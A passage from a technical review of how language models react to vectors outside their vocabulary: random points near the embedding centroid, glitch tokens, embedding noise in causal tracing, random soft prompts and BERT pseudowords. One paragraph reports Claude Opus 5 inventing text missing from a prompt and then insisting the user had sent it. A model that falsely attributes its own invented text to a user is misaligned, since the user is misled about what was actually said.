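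Another of Watkins's observations supports this account. When Watkins measured distance from the origin instead of the centroid, the orderly sequence of themes disappeared. Random points only 0.05 from the origin produced the variety found about 1.7 from the centroid. The vector for such a point is very short, but its direction is random and does not depend on the centroid, and normalisation lengthens it.

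Random points among the tokens must get such vague definitions because of their direction from the centroid. Normalisation doesn't explain it, since real tokens also lie about 1 from the centroid and so also have a cosine of about 0.86 with it. Training has adjusted the layers to respond to the direction from the centroid to "broccoli", while a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 1/64 with that or any other given direction.

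In *Mapping the semantic void II*, Watkins moved ten words along straight lines, towards the centroid and away from it, with the temperature at 0. These are some of the definitions for "broccoli":

| Distance from centroid | Definition |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.197 | "a person who is not a member of a group" |
| 0.512 to 0.5256 | "a person who is a member of the British Royal Family" |
| 0.5258 to 0.532 | "garden vegetable" |
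| 0.996 (the word itself) | "a vegetable with a green head and a stalk" |
| 5.9 to 94.2 | "a vegetable with a large head and a stalk" |
| 128.5 to 145.3957 | "a small, green, edible vegetable" with a pungent smell |
| 145.4402 and above | a member of a group |

For most of the ten words, the meaning disappeared as the vector moved towards the centroid, at a distance of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 from it, where the word's own step from the centroid is about half its usual length. The noise experiment gives a similar figure. If a rescaled vector is 1 away from the word and both are 1 from the centroid, the part of its step that still points towards the word has shrunk to half. Noise without rescaling doesn't shrink that part, which may be why traces of the meaning lasted so much longer. Both results fit a simple picture in which the word's step and the centroid both influence the definition, and the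 model gives the generic definition once the step falls to about half strength. The evidence is limited to ten words and their written definitions, with no measurements inside the network.

As the vectors moved outward, most of the words kept a recognisable meaning until a distance somewhere between 100 and 200. The vector's growing length can explain the loss, because the layers' updates barely alter a very long vector, as the derivation in the previous section showed. The change in direction is too small to explain it, at less than one degree between distances of 100 and 1,000. A commenter on the second post proposed an untested mechanism by which this could produce a generic definition. In this proposal, one attention head marks the inserted vector as the thing to define by adding a small component to the residual stream at that position, and a later head uses the mark to fetch the meaning.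 If the vector is enormous, normalisation shrinks the mark to almost nothing, so the later head can't detect it and the model completes the sentence as if there were no word to define.

The definitions often switched abruptly. A 0.03% change in distance switched the definition of "broccoli" from a vegetable to a member of a group. At temperature 0, this can happen when two possible openings are almost equally likely. The definition of "Laos" changed more gradually, from a country in Southeast Asia to a member of the Communist Party of Laos, then to a member of the Soviet Communist Party, and finally to a person in a group with a common interest. Some information about the vector evidently still affected the output after GPT-J had begun to write about people in groups.

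Normalisation also doesn't explain why the definitions are so varied at distances of 5 to 10. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, guessed that these distances are typical of concepts that take several tokens to write, such as "spotted salamander", which takes five. A transformer has to combine such tokens in its layers, and the combined vector might well be longer than a single token's embedding. But random sampling would almost never land near one of these vectors, because in 4,096 dimensions the chance that a random direction has a cosine above 0.3 with a given direction is less than one in 10⁸⁰. Even billions of phrases would leave nearly all of the space empty. If Kulveit is right about the distances, GPT-J's definitions must come from weak resemblances to many concepts at once.

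### What the model writes when there is nothing to define

In *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* (2024), Watkins repeated the experiment on fifteen more models from the GPT-2, Pythia, OpenLLaMA, Mistral and StableLM families, the largest with 12 billion parameters. All were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as chat assistants. Group membership was the most common theme. Eight of the sixteen models used exactly the same words to define some vector as a person outside the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Small round things and holes also recurred in several families.

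The models differed at large distances, where GPT-2 and the three largest Pythia models produced nonsense and stray punctuation instead of the generic definition. The same distance is also not equivalent across models, because the average token lies 0.17 from the centroid in Mistral 7B and 3.39 in the smallest GPT-2. A distance of 0.5 is therefore about three times the average in Mistral and about a seventh of it in GPT-2. Watkins adjusted the range of distances for such models. The results from the sixteen models are also not fully independent, because their training texts overlap. For example, GPT-J and the Pythia models were all trained on a collection called the Pile.

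The most informative test in the series involved no unusual vector. Watkins left the space between the quotation marks empty:

A typical definition of '' would be '

GPT-J defined the empty string as a person in "a group of people who share a common characteristic or trait", nearly the same definition it gives very distant vectors. Pythia 2.8B and 12B produced the sentence about the Latter-day Saints. A colleague of Watkins had access to GPT-4's base model, which responded to eleven wordings at temperature 0 with "a person who is not a member of the clergy". With other wordings or higher temperatures, it also gave definitions about holes and small round pieces of metal.

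These results show that the model can produce the strange definitions from a prompt made entirely of ordinary tokens. Watkins argued that this rules out any central role for normalisation, but normalisation may still determine when an inserted vector has too little influence to prevent those definitions. On this reading, the prompt supplies the default definition, and the vector's direction and length determine whether the model departs from it.

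The wording is probably so specific largely because of the temperature. One reader of the non-Mormons post pointed out that, at temperature 0, a model can build an unusual sentence out of steps that are each quite likely. "A person who is not a member of the" could begin the definition of many things. "Church" is a natural next word, and after "the Church of" there are few common options besides "England" and "Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints". Similarly, Watkins had found that GPT-4's base model, given the start of a definition up to "a member of the Church" at a temperature of 0.5, continued with the Latter-day Saints over 30% of the time and with England in nearly all other cases.

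Temperature 0 also hides how weak a preference is. If "a person" has a 10% probability as the opening of the definition and every other opening has less than 9%, the model will write "a person" every time. A hundred random vectors that leave these probabilities roughly unchanged will produce a hundred definitions of a person, so their agreement is not evidence about the vectors. The reader predicted that sampling at temperature 1 would give a more representative set of definitions.

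Another reader offered an explanation for contradictions such as "a person who is not a person", which several models produced. After "a person who is not a", an attention head should attend to the word being defined to find a suitable ending. If it finds no usable information there, the model falls back on the simpler behavior of repeating a noun it has just written. The reader proposed testing this by blocking attention to the first "person" and checking whether the model then produces a sensible ending, such as "librarian". If the contradiction remained, it would have to come from the inserted vector itself.

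The definitions vary with the vector, so a default answer can't be the whole explanation. The model defines vectors on the line through "broccoli" as a vegetable over a wide range of distances, but it doesn't define the empty string that way. For random points, though, there is no independent way to tell what the definition should be. If several openings for a definition are almost equally probable, any disturbance can tip the model towards one of them, and that may be the only reason it defined a point as a small yellowish mollusc.

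Recent chat models can also invent missing text instead of pointing out that it is missing. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026), a user gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 the words "see the below", followed by a dash and nothing else. The model often wrote the missing text, including long invented conversations, and later insisted that the user had sent it. The effect depended on the exact punctuation and settings, and some people couldn't reproduce it. As with the empty string, the prompt contained only ordinary tokens.

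### Glitch tokens

Some tokens in a model's vocabulary behave much like random vectors. Developers usually build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another, so a string that is common in the first, such as a Reddit username, can become a token that the model hardly ever receives in training. Its embedding then stays close to its random starting point. If such a token causes odd behaviour, researchers call it a glitch token.

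The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp" (with a space at the start). It turned up in early 2023, when a clustering experiment on GPT-J's embeddings kept returning the same few strange strings, which were the tokens nearest to the centroid. GPT-3 and the first version of ChatGPT often failed even to repeat them.

Watkins used these tokens to test GPT-3, whose embeddings OpenAI has never released. Asked to define " SolidGoldMagikarp", GPT-3 produced "a person who is not a member of the dominant culture". It defined "inventoryQuantity", which lies only 0.326 from the centroid in GPT-J, as a small, usually round ornament. These definitions are strikingly similar to those of the random vectors, but Watkins listed just eleven examples out of several dozen known glitch tokens, and nobody outside OpenAI can check where the tokens lie in GPT-3's embedding space.

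*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) shows how to find such tokens from the weights alone. In a model with separate input and output tables, a token that never appears in the training text gets no learning signal in the input table. Its row stays at its initial value, which is usually small, or shrinks towards zero if training includes weight decay. A short input embedding therefore suggests that a token may be unused. In a model that uses one table for both, training keeps adjusting an unused token's row to make the token less probable as output, which pushes all unused tokens in a common direction. For these models, Land and Bartolo measured how close each row was to the average of some rows they knew to be unused.

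GPT-J has separate input and output tables, so Watkins's changes to the input table didn't affect the output scores. The vectors of its glitch tokens are short only in comparison with those of other tokens. Those closest to the centroid have a length of a little over 1.7, against an average of about 2, because the whole cloud is displaced from the origin. We would expect this if Xiao's bias is the cause, since adding the bias to a row near zero would leave that row near the bias.

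To confirm their candidates, Land and Bartolo took the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary and tested each token with prompts that would make the model repeat it if it were normal. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%. GPT-J had 200 under-trained tokens among 999 candidates. GPT-2 has the same vocabulary but different training data, and the two versions they tested had only 49 and 67. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, so the problem comes from the training rather than the string itself. Across the models they tested, under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. For the open model OLMo, they also tested all 49,575 eligible tokens and found 191 under-trained ones, 175 of which were in the 2% shortlist.

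*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024) catalogued 7,895 glitch tokens and used their clustering in embedding space to find more. *GlitchProber* (2024) detects glitch tokens by the abnormal activations they cause inside the network, and repairs them by bringing those activations back into the normal range.

The newest study, *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), counts many more tokens as glitches than earlier work did. It tested whether ten models could repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. The models failed at least one task on between 12% and 20% of the tokens, including 29,451 of the 248,320 in Qwen3.8-27B. Most of these tokens were probably trained, since a model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters.

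Their repair changes which rows the lookup returns and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It replaces a glitch token with a sequence of other tokens that spells the same text, chosen by testing how the model behaves with each option. This fixed 85% of the failures on average. Some of that gain may come only from short pieces being easier to spell and count, but the repair also helped with tasks that depend on recognising the string. On 2,000 sampled glitch tokens from each of five models, accuracy rose from 39.5% to 65.7% at copying text exactly, and from 43.7% to 69.3% at answering questions about named things. The characters were the same before and after, so in the cases the repair fixed, the model could handle the text and had failed because of the glitch token's vector.

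## Adding noise to a prompt's embeddings, or random vectors beside them

A random vector has no correct definition, so it is hard to judge what a model writes about one. Researchers can avoid this problem by starting with an ordinary prompt that has a known answer. They either add noise to the embeddings of its words or insert random vectors beside them. The correct answer stays the same, so they can measure how much the noise or random vectors reduce the model's accuracy.

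### Noise as a tool for locating facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used noise to find out which parts of a network recall a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should continue with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save the vector at every position and layer.
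2. In the corrupted run, they add Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The model is then much less likely to predict "Seattle".
3. In the restoration run, they corrupt the prompt again but put one saved vector back in its place. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector held enough information to recover the fact.

Across 1,000 facts the model knew, the correct token had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. Restoring the most effective single vector at the subject's last token ("Needle") raised the average to 19.5%. The effect was largest around layer 15 of 48, and at that token the feed-forward steps contributed much more than attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward steps in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject while the model processes its last token.

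Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings, because noise of one standard deviation had very little effect. If the embeddings spread about equally in all directions around their average, noise of one standard deviation is about as long as the vector from the average to a word's embedding. Adding the noise to that vector gives a new one whose cosine similarity to the original is about 0.71 (1/√2). With three standard deviations, the similarity is about 0.32 (1/√10).

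Even a cosine similarity of 0.32 is far above the roughly 0.025 typical of two random directions in GPT-2 XL's 1,600 dimensions. A program that compared the noisy vector with every row of the embedding matrix would almost always find the right word, so the vector still contains the information about the subject. The model fails because training never required its layers to recover a word from a vector like this.

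Researchers still use causal tracing with the same amount of noise. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) applies it to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward units. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In all four models that paper covers, restoration worked best at the subject's last token in the early to middle layers and at the answer's position in the upper layers.

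### Noise and word replacement give different maps

Another way to corrupt a prompt is to replace its subject with a similar one. "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in", and every input vector is still a row of the embedding matrix. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts. With noise, they found the same peak in GPT-2 XL's feed-forward layers as Meng and colleagues. It was two to five times as high as the peak with replacement, which hardly stood out. However, replacement gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

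Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disturbs more than the fact under study. They tested this on the smallest GPT-2 model with sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". Certain attention heads in late layers copy the missing name, and on unaltered sentences they put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads worked as usual and attended to "John", which was now the right ending. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads put 0.26 of their attention on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

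They then restored the output of some earlier heads that normally steer the copying heads. This fully restored the model's preference for "Mary" after a word had been replaced, but only about half of it after noise had been added. They call this evidence tentative and recommend replacing a word wherever a suitable substitute exists.

The maps would differ somewhat even if noise had no side effects, because "Colosseum" is evidence for Rome that a restored vector has to outweigh, while noise mostly weakens the evidence for Paris. Neither method shows that a layer is necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that putting clean activations into a corrupted run identifies those that are sufficient for the behaviour. Finding the necessary ones requires putting corrupted activations into a clean run.

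### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, also uses out-of-vocabulary vectors, although its purpose is to explain a model's output for ordinary text. It assigns each part of the input a share of the output. The user picks a baseline *b*, such as a vector of zeros for every word, and moves in a straight line from *b* to the real input *x*. The score of the input's component *i* is

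score*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*) × (average slope of the output *F* with respect to component *i* along the line)

The scores add up exactly to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*b*). But nearly all the points on the line are out-of-vocabulary vectors, and the model's behaviour there can change how the total divides among the words.

A toy example shows how. Let *a* and *b* now stand for two words, each either absent (0) or present (1), and let the output be *ab*, which is 1 only if both are present. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the average slope is ½ for each word, so each gets a score of ½. Now take a second model whose output is

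*ab* + 3(*a* − *b*)*a*(1 − *a*)

The extra term is zero whenever *a* is 0 or 1, so the two models agree on every real input. But on the line between those inputs, the extra term raises the average slope for *a* by ½ and lowers the slope for *b* by ½, so the first word gets a score of 1 and the second gets 0. The scores therefore depend on behaviour that the training data did not determine.

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) replaces the straight line with a series of real words that lie between the baseline and the word being explained. This method beat integrated gradients and other gradient methods in eight of nine settings. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) marks evenly spaced points on the line, then looks for a word near each one. Both methods avoid evaluating the model far from any word, but they only partly solve the problem. The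 gradient at a real word still measures the effect of tiny steps away from it, in directions where there may be no other words.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) keeps the straight line but moves only one word at a time, leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. Where possible, it starts from the "mask" token, which some models learn to treat as a gap in the text. The scores of the word's components then add up to the output for the full sentence minus the output with that word masked, whatever the model outputs at the points in between. In the toy example, moving *a* from 0 to 1 while *b* stays at 1 gives a score of 1 in both models. The out-of-vocabulary points therefore affect only how the word's total is divided among the components of its vector.

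### How much noise a model can tolerate

Studies usually report the standard deviation σ of the noise added to each number, but the same σ can be small in one model and large in another. In a model with *d* dimensions, the noise vector has a length of about σ√*d*, which we should compare with the length of an embedding. Two studies from 2026 used noise to find mistakes in a model's answers, and their noise settings differ a hundredfold.

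Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, added noise with σ = 0.001 to the embedding of every token in a question and its answer. The model's continuations stayed coherent, and most token probabilities barely changed. In a puzzle about football players swapping positions, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly wrote that a player was now "left" midfielder. The noise lowered the probability of "left" from 77.3% to 69.6% and raised that of the correct word, "right", from 22.2% to 29.5%. The probability of a harmless "At" elsewhere in the answer fell only from 25.2% to 24.8%.

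In 40% of 300 faulty maths answers from this model, the first wrong step was among the 10% of steps most sensitive to noise. Ranking the steps by the uncertainty of the model's predictions found it in 20% of the answers. Sensitivity to noise was less useful for finding false claims in biographies, where comparing several sampled answers worked better.

In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) looked for factual errors that a model makes with high confidence. They expected such errors to depend on fragile memorisation, so that noise added to the question's embeddings would sharply change the gradient of the model's loss. Their theory is an approximation for small changes, but their default noise (σ = 0.1) is about 14 times as long as the embeddings in Llama-3-8B, so a noisy vector has a cosine similarity of only about 0.07 with the original word's embedding.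 Their score for detecting these errors correlated strongly with a direct measurement of sharpness (*r* = 0.855) and beat other detectors, but the theory can't explain why it should work so far from the word embeddings.

*False Fixed Points* (2025) casts doubt on the general idea that confident errors are more fragile than facts. It measured how much adding noise changed the final layer's output, and found almost no difference between confident right answers and confident wrong ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, the noise ranged from about 0.2 to 3.7 times the length of an average embedding (σ from 0.0025 to 0.05). The two studies measured different quantities, so both results could be correct.

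Most recent measurements of accuracy under increasing noise come from models that reason without words, by feeding their own hidden vectors back in as inputs. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) reports these accuracies for a GPT-2 model of this kind:

| Noise (σ) | Noise from the first step | Noise from step 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.33% | 42.33% |
| 0.3 | 42.45% | 42.47% |
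| 0.75 | 41.17% | 42.00% |
| 1 | 39.24% | 41.17% |
| 1.5 | 30.04% | 37.39% |
| 2 | 18.13% | 32.10% |

Jerge and Evans (2026), in *NoisyCoconut*, found a similar curve in five open models. Accuracy stayed within 2% to 5% of its normal level until the noise was about a fifth as large as the vector it disturbed, and then fell steeply.

High-dimensional geometry plausibly explains this shape. Moderate noise adds very little along any one direction, so it hardly affects a layer that responds to a few particular directions. Larger noise makes up most of the vector's length, and normalisation then shrinks the part that belongs to the word. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) reports a related result for noise inside the upper layers. Accuracy on a question-answering test was 70.83% with small additive noise and 70.11% without it. Setting a random 1% of those layers'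 outputs to zero, which removes information instead of blurring it, lowered accuracy to 67.50%.

A model can also answer correctly and still detect the disturbance. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) disturbed every layer while a model processed a chosen sentence, then asked the model a two-choice question about what had happened. Most of the models tested could report the noise. The noise was added to the layers, not the input embeddings, so the result doesn't show that a model would recognise a noisy word.

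Some models were also trained on noisy embeddings. *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) added noise to the embeddings while fine-tuning models to follow instructions. The noise raised LLaMA-2-7B's score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat replies, from 29.79% to 64.69%. If a model trained this way tolerates noise, the training may be the reason, so its tolerance is weak evidence of how models respond to vectors they weren't trained on.

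### Random vectors beside an intact prompt

In *From Noise to Diversity* (2026), researchers in South Korea left the prompt's embeddings unchanged and inserted extra random vectors, which they call random soft prompts. They draw each number in these vectors independently from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as all the numbers in the embedding matrix taken together.

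The recipe makes the vectors roughly as long as real embeddings. In one experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, σ was 0.0226, which gives each vector a length of about 1.35. The researchers usually inserted 10 to 20 vectors, either before the whole prompt (a prefix) or right after the question (a suffix), and drew new vectors for each attempt at an answer.

They also derived how much attention the vectors receive. Suppose that an attention head can draw on *n* real tokens and *L* random vectors. Before softmax divides by the total, each position contributes the exponential of its score. Call the sum of these contributions *S* for the real tokens and *R* for the random vectors. The attention mass on the random vectors is *R*/(*S* + *R*). If *g* is the logarithm of the average real contribution divided by the average random one, this becomes

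*w* = *L* / (*L* + *n* · e^*g*)

As the model writes, *n* grows and *L* stays the same, so *w* falls unless *g* falls fast enough to compensate. The table gives *w* for 20 random vectors.

| Gap *g* | *n* = 100 | *n* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 2% |
| 2.5 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 5 | 0.13% | 0.013% |

The first row assumes that a random vector attracts as much attention as a real token, which is not typical. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average gap ranged from about 2.5 to 9.8, depending on the layer and on how much of the answer the model had written. For a head with a gap in that range, the random vectors receive less than 2% of the attention, even in a short prompt. Individual heads can have much smaller gaps, so a few heads may cause most of the effect.

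Random vectors disturb the model's output most at the start of the answer. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. With random vectors after the question, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct had an average entropy of 0.194 over the first 5% of its answer, compared with 0.133 normally. Over the whole answer, the gap was smaller, with averages of 0.105 and 0.087. When the vectors came before the prompt, early entropy was 0.137, close to normal.

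### When random vectors help and when they hurt

The researchers mainly used three sets of maths problems: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH-500 (500 harder problems) and AIME24 (30 problems from a 2024 contest). The effect of the vectors depended heavily on the model, the prompt format and the vectors' position. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for one draw of the vectors. "Chat" means the prompt contained chat markers, which the base models in the last four rows had not been fine-tuned to expect.

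| Model and format | No vectors | Prefix | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, chat | 85.75% | 76.35% | 86.73% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, chat | 95.45% | 94.92% | 95.68% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, plain text | 84.15% | 84.31% | 54.13% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, chat | 58.30% | 56.41% | 75.97% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, plain text | 77.86% | 74.30% | 58.61% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, chat | 37.45% | 67.02% | 50.64% |

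The large gains all come from base models with chat markers, a format that had already lowered their scores by 26 to 40 percentage points. The random vectors recovered part of that drop, but on GSM8K neither model got back to its plain-text score. Llama with a prefix averaged 76.30% over five draws, so its loss was not due to an unlucky draw.

The position of the random vectors may explain the severe losses in plain text. When the vectors are a suffix to plain text, the model has to predict the first word of its answer at the position of the last one, where the residual stream began as noise. In the chat format, several ordinary markers separate the suffix from the answer.

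For models with the right format, the gains in accuracy were small, and the way the researchers chose *L*, the number of vectors, makes them harder to interpret. They tried 10, 15 and 20 vectors for each model and benchmark and reported the length they selected. For Llama, this was 15 on MATH-500 and 20 on GSM8K. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, it was 20 on MATH-500 and 10 on GSM8K. They don't mention using a separate set of problems to make this choice. Picking the best of three noisy scores raises the result slightly, and the score without vectors was not picked this way.

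In a separate test, the exact number of random vectors seemed to matter little for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. The model scored 73.00% on MATH-500 without them, between 73.1% and 74.5% with up to 32, and 71.08% with 128. Its accuracy also stayed within a percentage point when the researchers made the vectors four times shorter or longer, as we would expect if normalisation removes most of the difference in length.

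Outside mathematics, the clearest gains were in programming. With a random prefix, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score on one coding test rose from 45.70% to 51.92%, and every average on the two coding tests rose by at least two points. On multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and common sense, accuracy changed by less than a point.

### Random vectors compared with a higher temperature

Raising the sampling temperature also makes a model's answers more varied, but unlike adding random vectors, it can't change the order in which the model ranks the next tokens. For the first token of the answer, the rank correlation between the orders with and without random vectors was 0.709, where 1 would mean no change. By a standard measure of the distance between distributions, random vectors caused a shift between those caused by temperatures 2 and 3. The 1.5B model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 73.30%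 with random vectors at temperature 1, compared with 20.77% at temperature 2 and 1.42% at temperature 3 without them.

This comparison favours the random vectors because it matches the size of the change only at the first token. A high temperature disturbs every later token just as much, while the influence of the random vectors fades. The researchers also tried temperatures that started high and gradually fell. These did worse than a constant temperature of 1, but even the mildest schedule stayed above 1.8 for about 110 tokens. Raising the temperature for just the first few tokens would be a closer match, but they don't report that test.

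Variety is useful when a model gets several attempts. Pass@*N* is the share of problems for which at least one of *N* attempts is correct. The table gives Pass@16 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct at temperature 1.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|
| No random vectors | 91.80% | 20.00% |
| New random vectors for each attempt | 92.80% | 36.67% |

On AIME24, the model solved 11 problems with random vectors, including all 6 that it solved with the normal method. It solved 9 when the same random vectors were used for all 16 attempts, so drawing new ones each time accounts for only part of the gain. If the two methods were equally good, there would be about a 1 in 32 chance that all five problems on which they differed would favour the random vectors, so this is suggestive but not strong evidence.

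One of the five asked about a list of numbers whose median is not in the list, which is possible only if the list has an even length. The model considered an even length in 3 of 16 normal attempts and in 6 of 16 with random vectors. It reached the right answer in none of the normal attempts and in 3 with random vectors, although two of those three involved partly faulty reasoning. The random vectors contained nothing about medians, but they apparently made the model start its answers in more varied ways, and some of those openings led toward the right answer.

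The largest gain came on a set of 32,737 hard problems. In eight attempts each, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved 49.68% of them with random vectors and 23.75% without. But the researchers had chosen problems that the same model, without random vectors, solved at most once in four attempts. Any method that fails on somewhat different problems would appear better on such a set, even if it were no better overall. The extra solutions were still useful as training data: after fine-tuning on them, the model averaged 43.77% on five benchmarks without random vectors, compared with 42.11% after fine-tuning on solutions from normal attempts.

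These experiments don't show that the vectors need to be out-of-vocabulary. The researchers varied the distribution, length and number of the random vectors, but reported no test with random ordinary tokens in the same positions. A string of irrelevant words might also make the openings of answers more varied.

### Replacing trained vectors with random ones

The researchers designed random soft prompts partly as a control for trained ones. When a trained soft prompt improves a model's answers, the improvement might come from what the vectors contain, or merely from having extra vectors in the input. They tested three training methods:

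- TTSV puts 20 vectors in front of the prompt and trains them to make the model's predictions more certain.
- LTPO adjusts 8 vectors separately for each problem to raise the model's confidence.
- SoftCoT inserts 4 vectors that come from a second, assistant model.

They then replaced all the trained vectors with random ones, or kept the trained vectors and shuffled the numbers within each. Shuffling preserves a vector's length but changes its direction. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on MATH-500, where the model scored 73.00% with no inserted vectors:

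| Method | Trained | Replaced with random | Numbers shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTSV | 72.33% | 75.13% | 71.93% |
| LTPO | 74.07% | 73.80% | 74.00% |
| SoftCoT | 72.87% | 73.67% | 74.80% |

The vectors' exact contents made no consistent difference. But the trained vectors had barely helped, and two of the three methods scored below the model without any inserted vectors, so there was little gain for replacement to remove. The 7B version scored 83.20% on MATH-500 with no inserted vectors. Replacing the trained vectors lowered its score from 83.60% to 82.13% for TTSV and from 83.67% to 82.53% for SoftCoT, erasing both methods' small gains, and left LTPO unchanged at 82.87%.

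To rule out the possibility that the model was ignoring the inserted vectors, the researchers trained TTSV and SoftCoT with a learning rate 1,000 times higher. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 72.33% to 4.20% with TTSV and from 72.87% to 30.60% with SoftCoT. Random vectors in the same 20 positions left accuracy at 75.13%, which is evidence that the choice of vectors matters a great deal, and not only the act of inserting them. The overtrained vectors may have become extremely long, which could partly explain the drop.

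The tasks also left little information for the vectors to add. Each prompt already contained the full problem and an instruction to reason step by step, and both TTSV and LTPO train for the model's confidence instead of for correct answers. It is easier to tell whether a vector carries information when the rest of the prompt leaves something out. In the small model of Petrov and colleagues, for example, only the trained prefix indicated which of four tasks to perform. Random vectors could not have replaced that prefix, because they contain no information about the task. They also could not replace a neologism, a new vocabulary item whose embedding researchers train to stand for a particular concept.

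## Vectors that lie between two words

Noise and random vectors have no meaning of their own, but a straight line between two words has an ordinary input with a known answer at each end. Researchers can therefore follow how the output changes along the line. It is harder to tell whether the model treats the points in between as something new or as one of the two words.

### Building a vector for one sense of a word

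The word "in" has a single row in the embedding matrix, but it refers to a place in "The event is in London" and to a time in "The event is in October". Karidi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Putting Words in BERT's Mouth*, looked for separate input vectors for such senses. BERT learned to fill in masked words using the text on both sides of the gap. Their method uses this ability:

1. Run BERT on "The event is in London" and save its output vector *x* at the position of "in".
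2. Put a random vector *z* in place of the embedding of "in". Keep BERT frozen and adjust *z* by gradient descent to make |BERT(*z*) − *x*|² as small as possible. Repeat from five random starts and keep the best result.
3. Mask "London", leave *z* where "in" stood, and see which words BERT predicts for the gap.

They call the resulting vector a pseudoword, meaning a single out-of-vocabulary vector that stands where a word would stand.

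The test used 94 short sentences covering eight ambiguous words. BERT's top prediction fitted the original sense 39.8% of the time with the ordinary embedding and 77.6% of the time with the pseudoword. For example, when "Monday" was masked in "The dinner is on Monday", BERT predicted "fire", "offer" and "sale" with the ordinary embedding of "on", and "Sunday", "Saturday" and "Thursday" with the pseudoword. Random vectors had negligible accuracy.

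The ordinary embedding of "in" also solves the equation in step 2 perfectly, because it produced *x*. Solving the equation therefore doesn't guarantee that the pseudoword contains the sense. The pseudoword apparently contains it because the search starts from random vectors and ends at a solution other than the ordinary embedding.

The pseudoword also contains more than the word's sense, because BERT's output vector for "in" already contains information from "London" and some of this carries over. The top prediction was the exact masked word in 24.5% of cases, compared with 5.3% for the ordinary embedding. Pseudowords also usually failed when moved to new sentences. For example, a vector made from "for" in "The book is for reading" often still produced "reading" after "The cup is for", where "drinking" would fit. Training one vector on 14 sentences that use the word in the same sense worked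 better, with 57.4% of top predictions correct in new sentences, compared with 31.5% for the ordinary embedding.

*Rare Words* (Schick and Schütze, 2019) had already introduced a similar method, "one-token approximation", for words that BERT's tokenizer splits into pieces, such as "unicycle". It searches for one vector that can replace all the pieces while changing the vectors of the neighbouring words as little as possible at every layer. Karidi and colleagues, who don't cite this work, instead match the output at the word's own position. Schick and Schütze fitted each vector in many contexts, with a random word on either side. On tests of word knowledge, the single vectors did almost as well as the original pieces and much better than the average of the pieces' embeddings. That average also lies between tokens, so a point between tokens need not have their combined meaning.

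### Sense voids

Karidi and colleagues then made pairs of pseudowords from sentences that use the same word in two senses, and moved along the line between them:

*z*(α) = (1 − α)*z*₁ + α*z*₂, with α from 0 to 1

The table shows BERT's top five predictions for two of the 40 pairs. The first pair comes from "in London" and "in August", and the second from "on the plate" and "on Wednesday".

| α | "The event is in …" | "The dinner is on the …" |
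|---|---|---|
| 0 | London, Dublin, Edinburgh, Paris, Sydney | table, house, menu, line, way |
| 0.4 | Toronto, London, June, Dublin, Melbourne | same, usual, winner, evening, weekend |
| 0.8 | June, July, March, September, April | evening, weekend, Sunday, Wednesday, village |
| 1 | July, September, June, March, August | Wednesday, Sunday, weekend, same, Saturday |

On average, predictions shifted gradually from one sense to the other. But some pairs switched abruptly, some mixed the two senses, and some passed through a region where the predictions fitted neither, as "same", "usual" and "winner" do here. Karidi and colleagues call these regions "sense voids".

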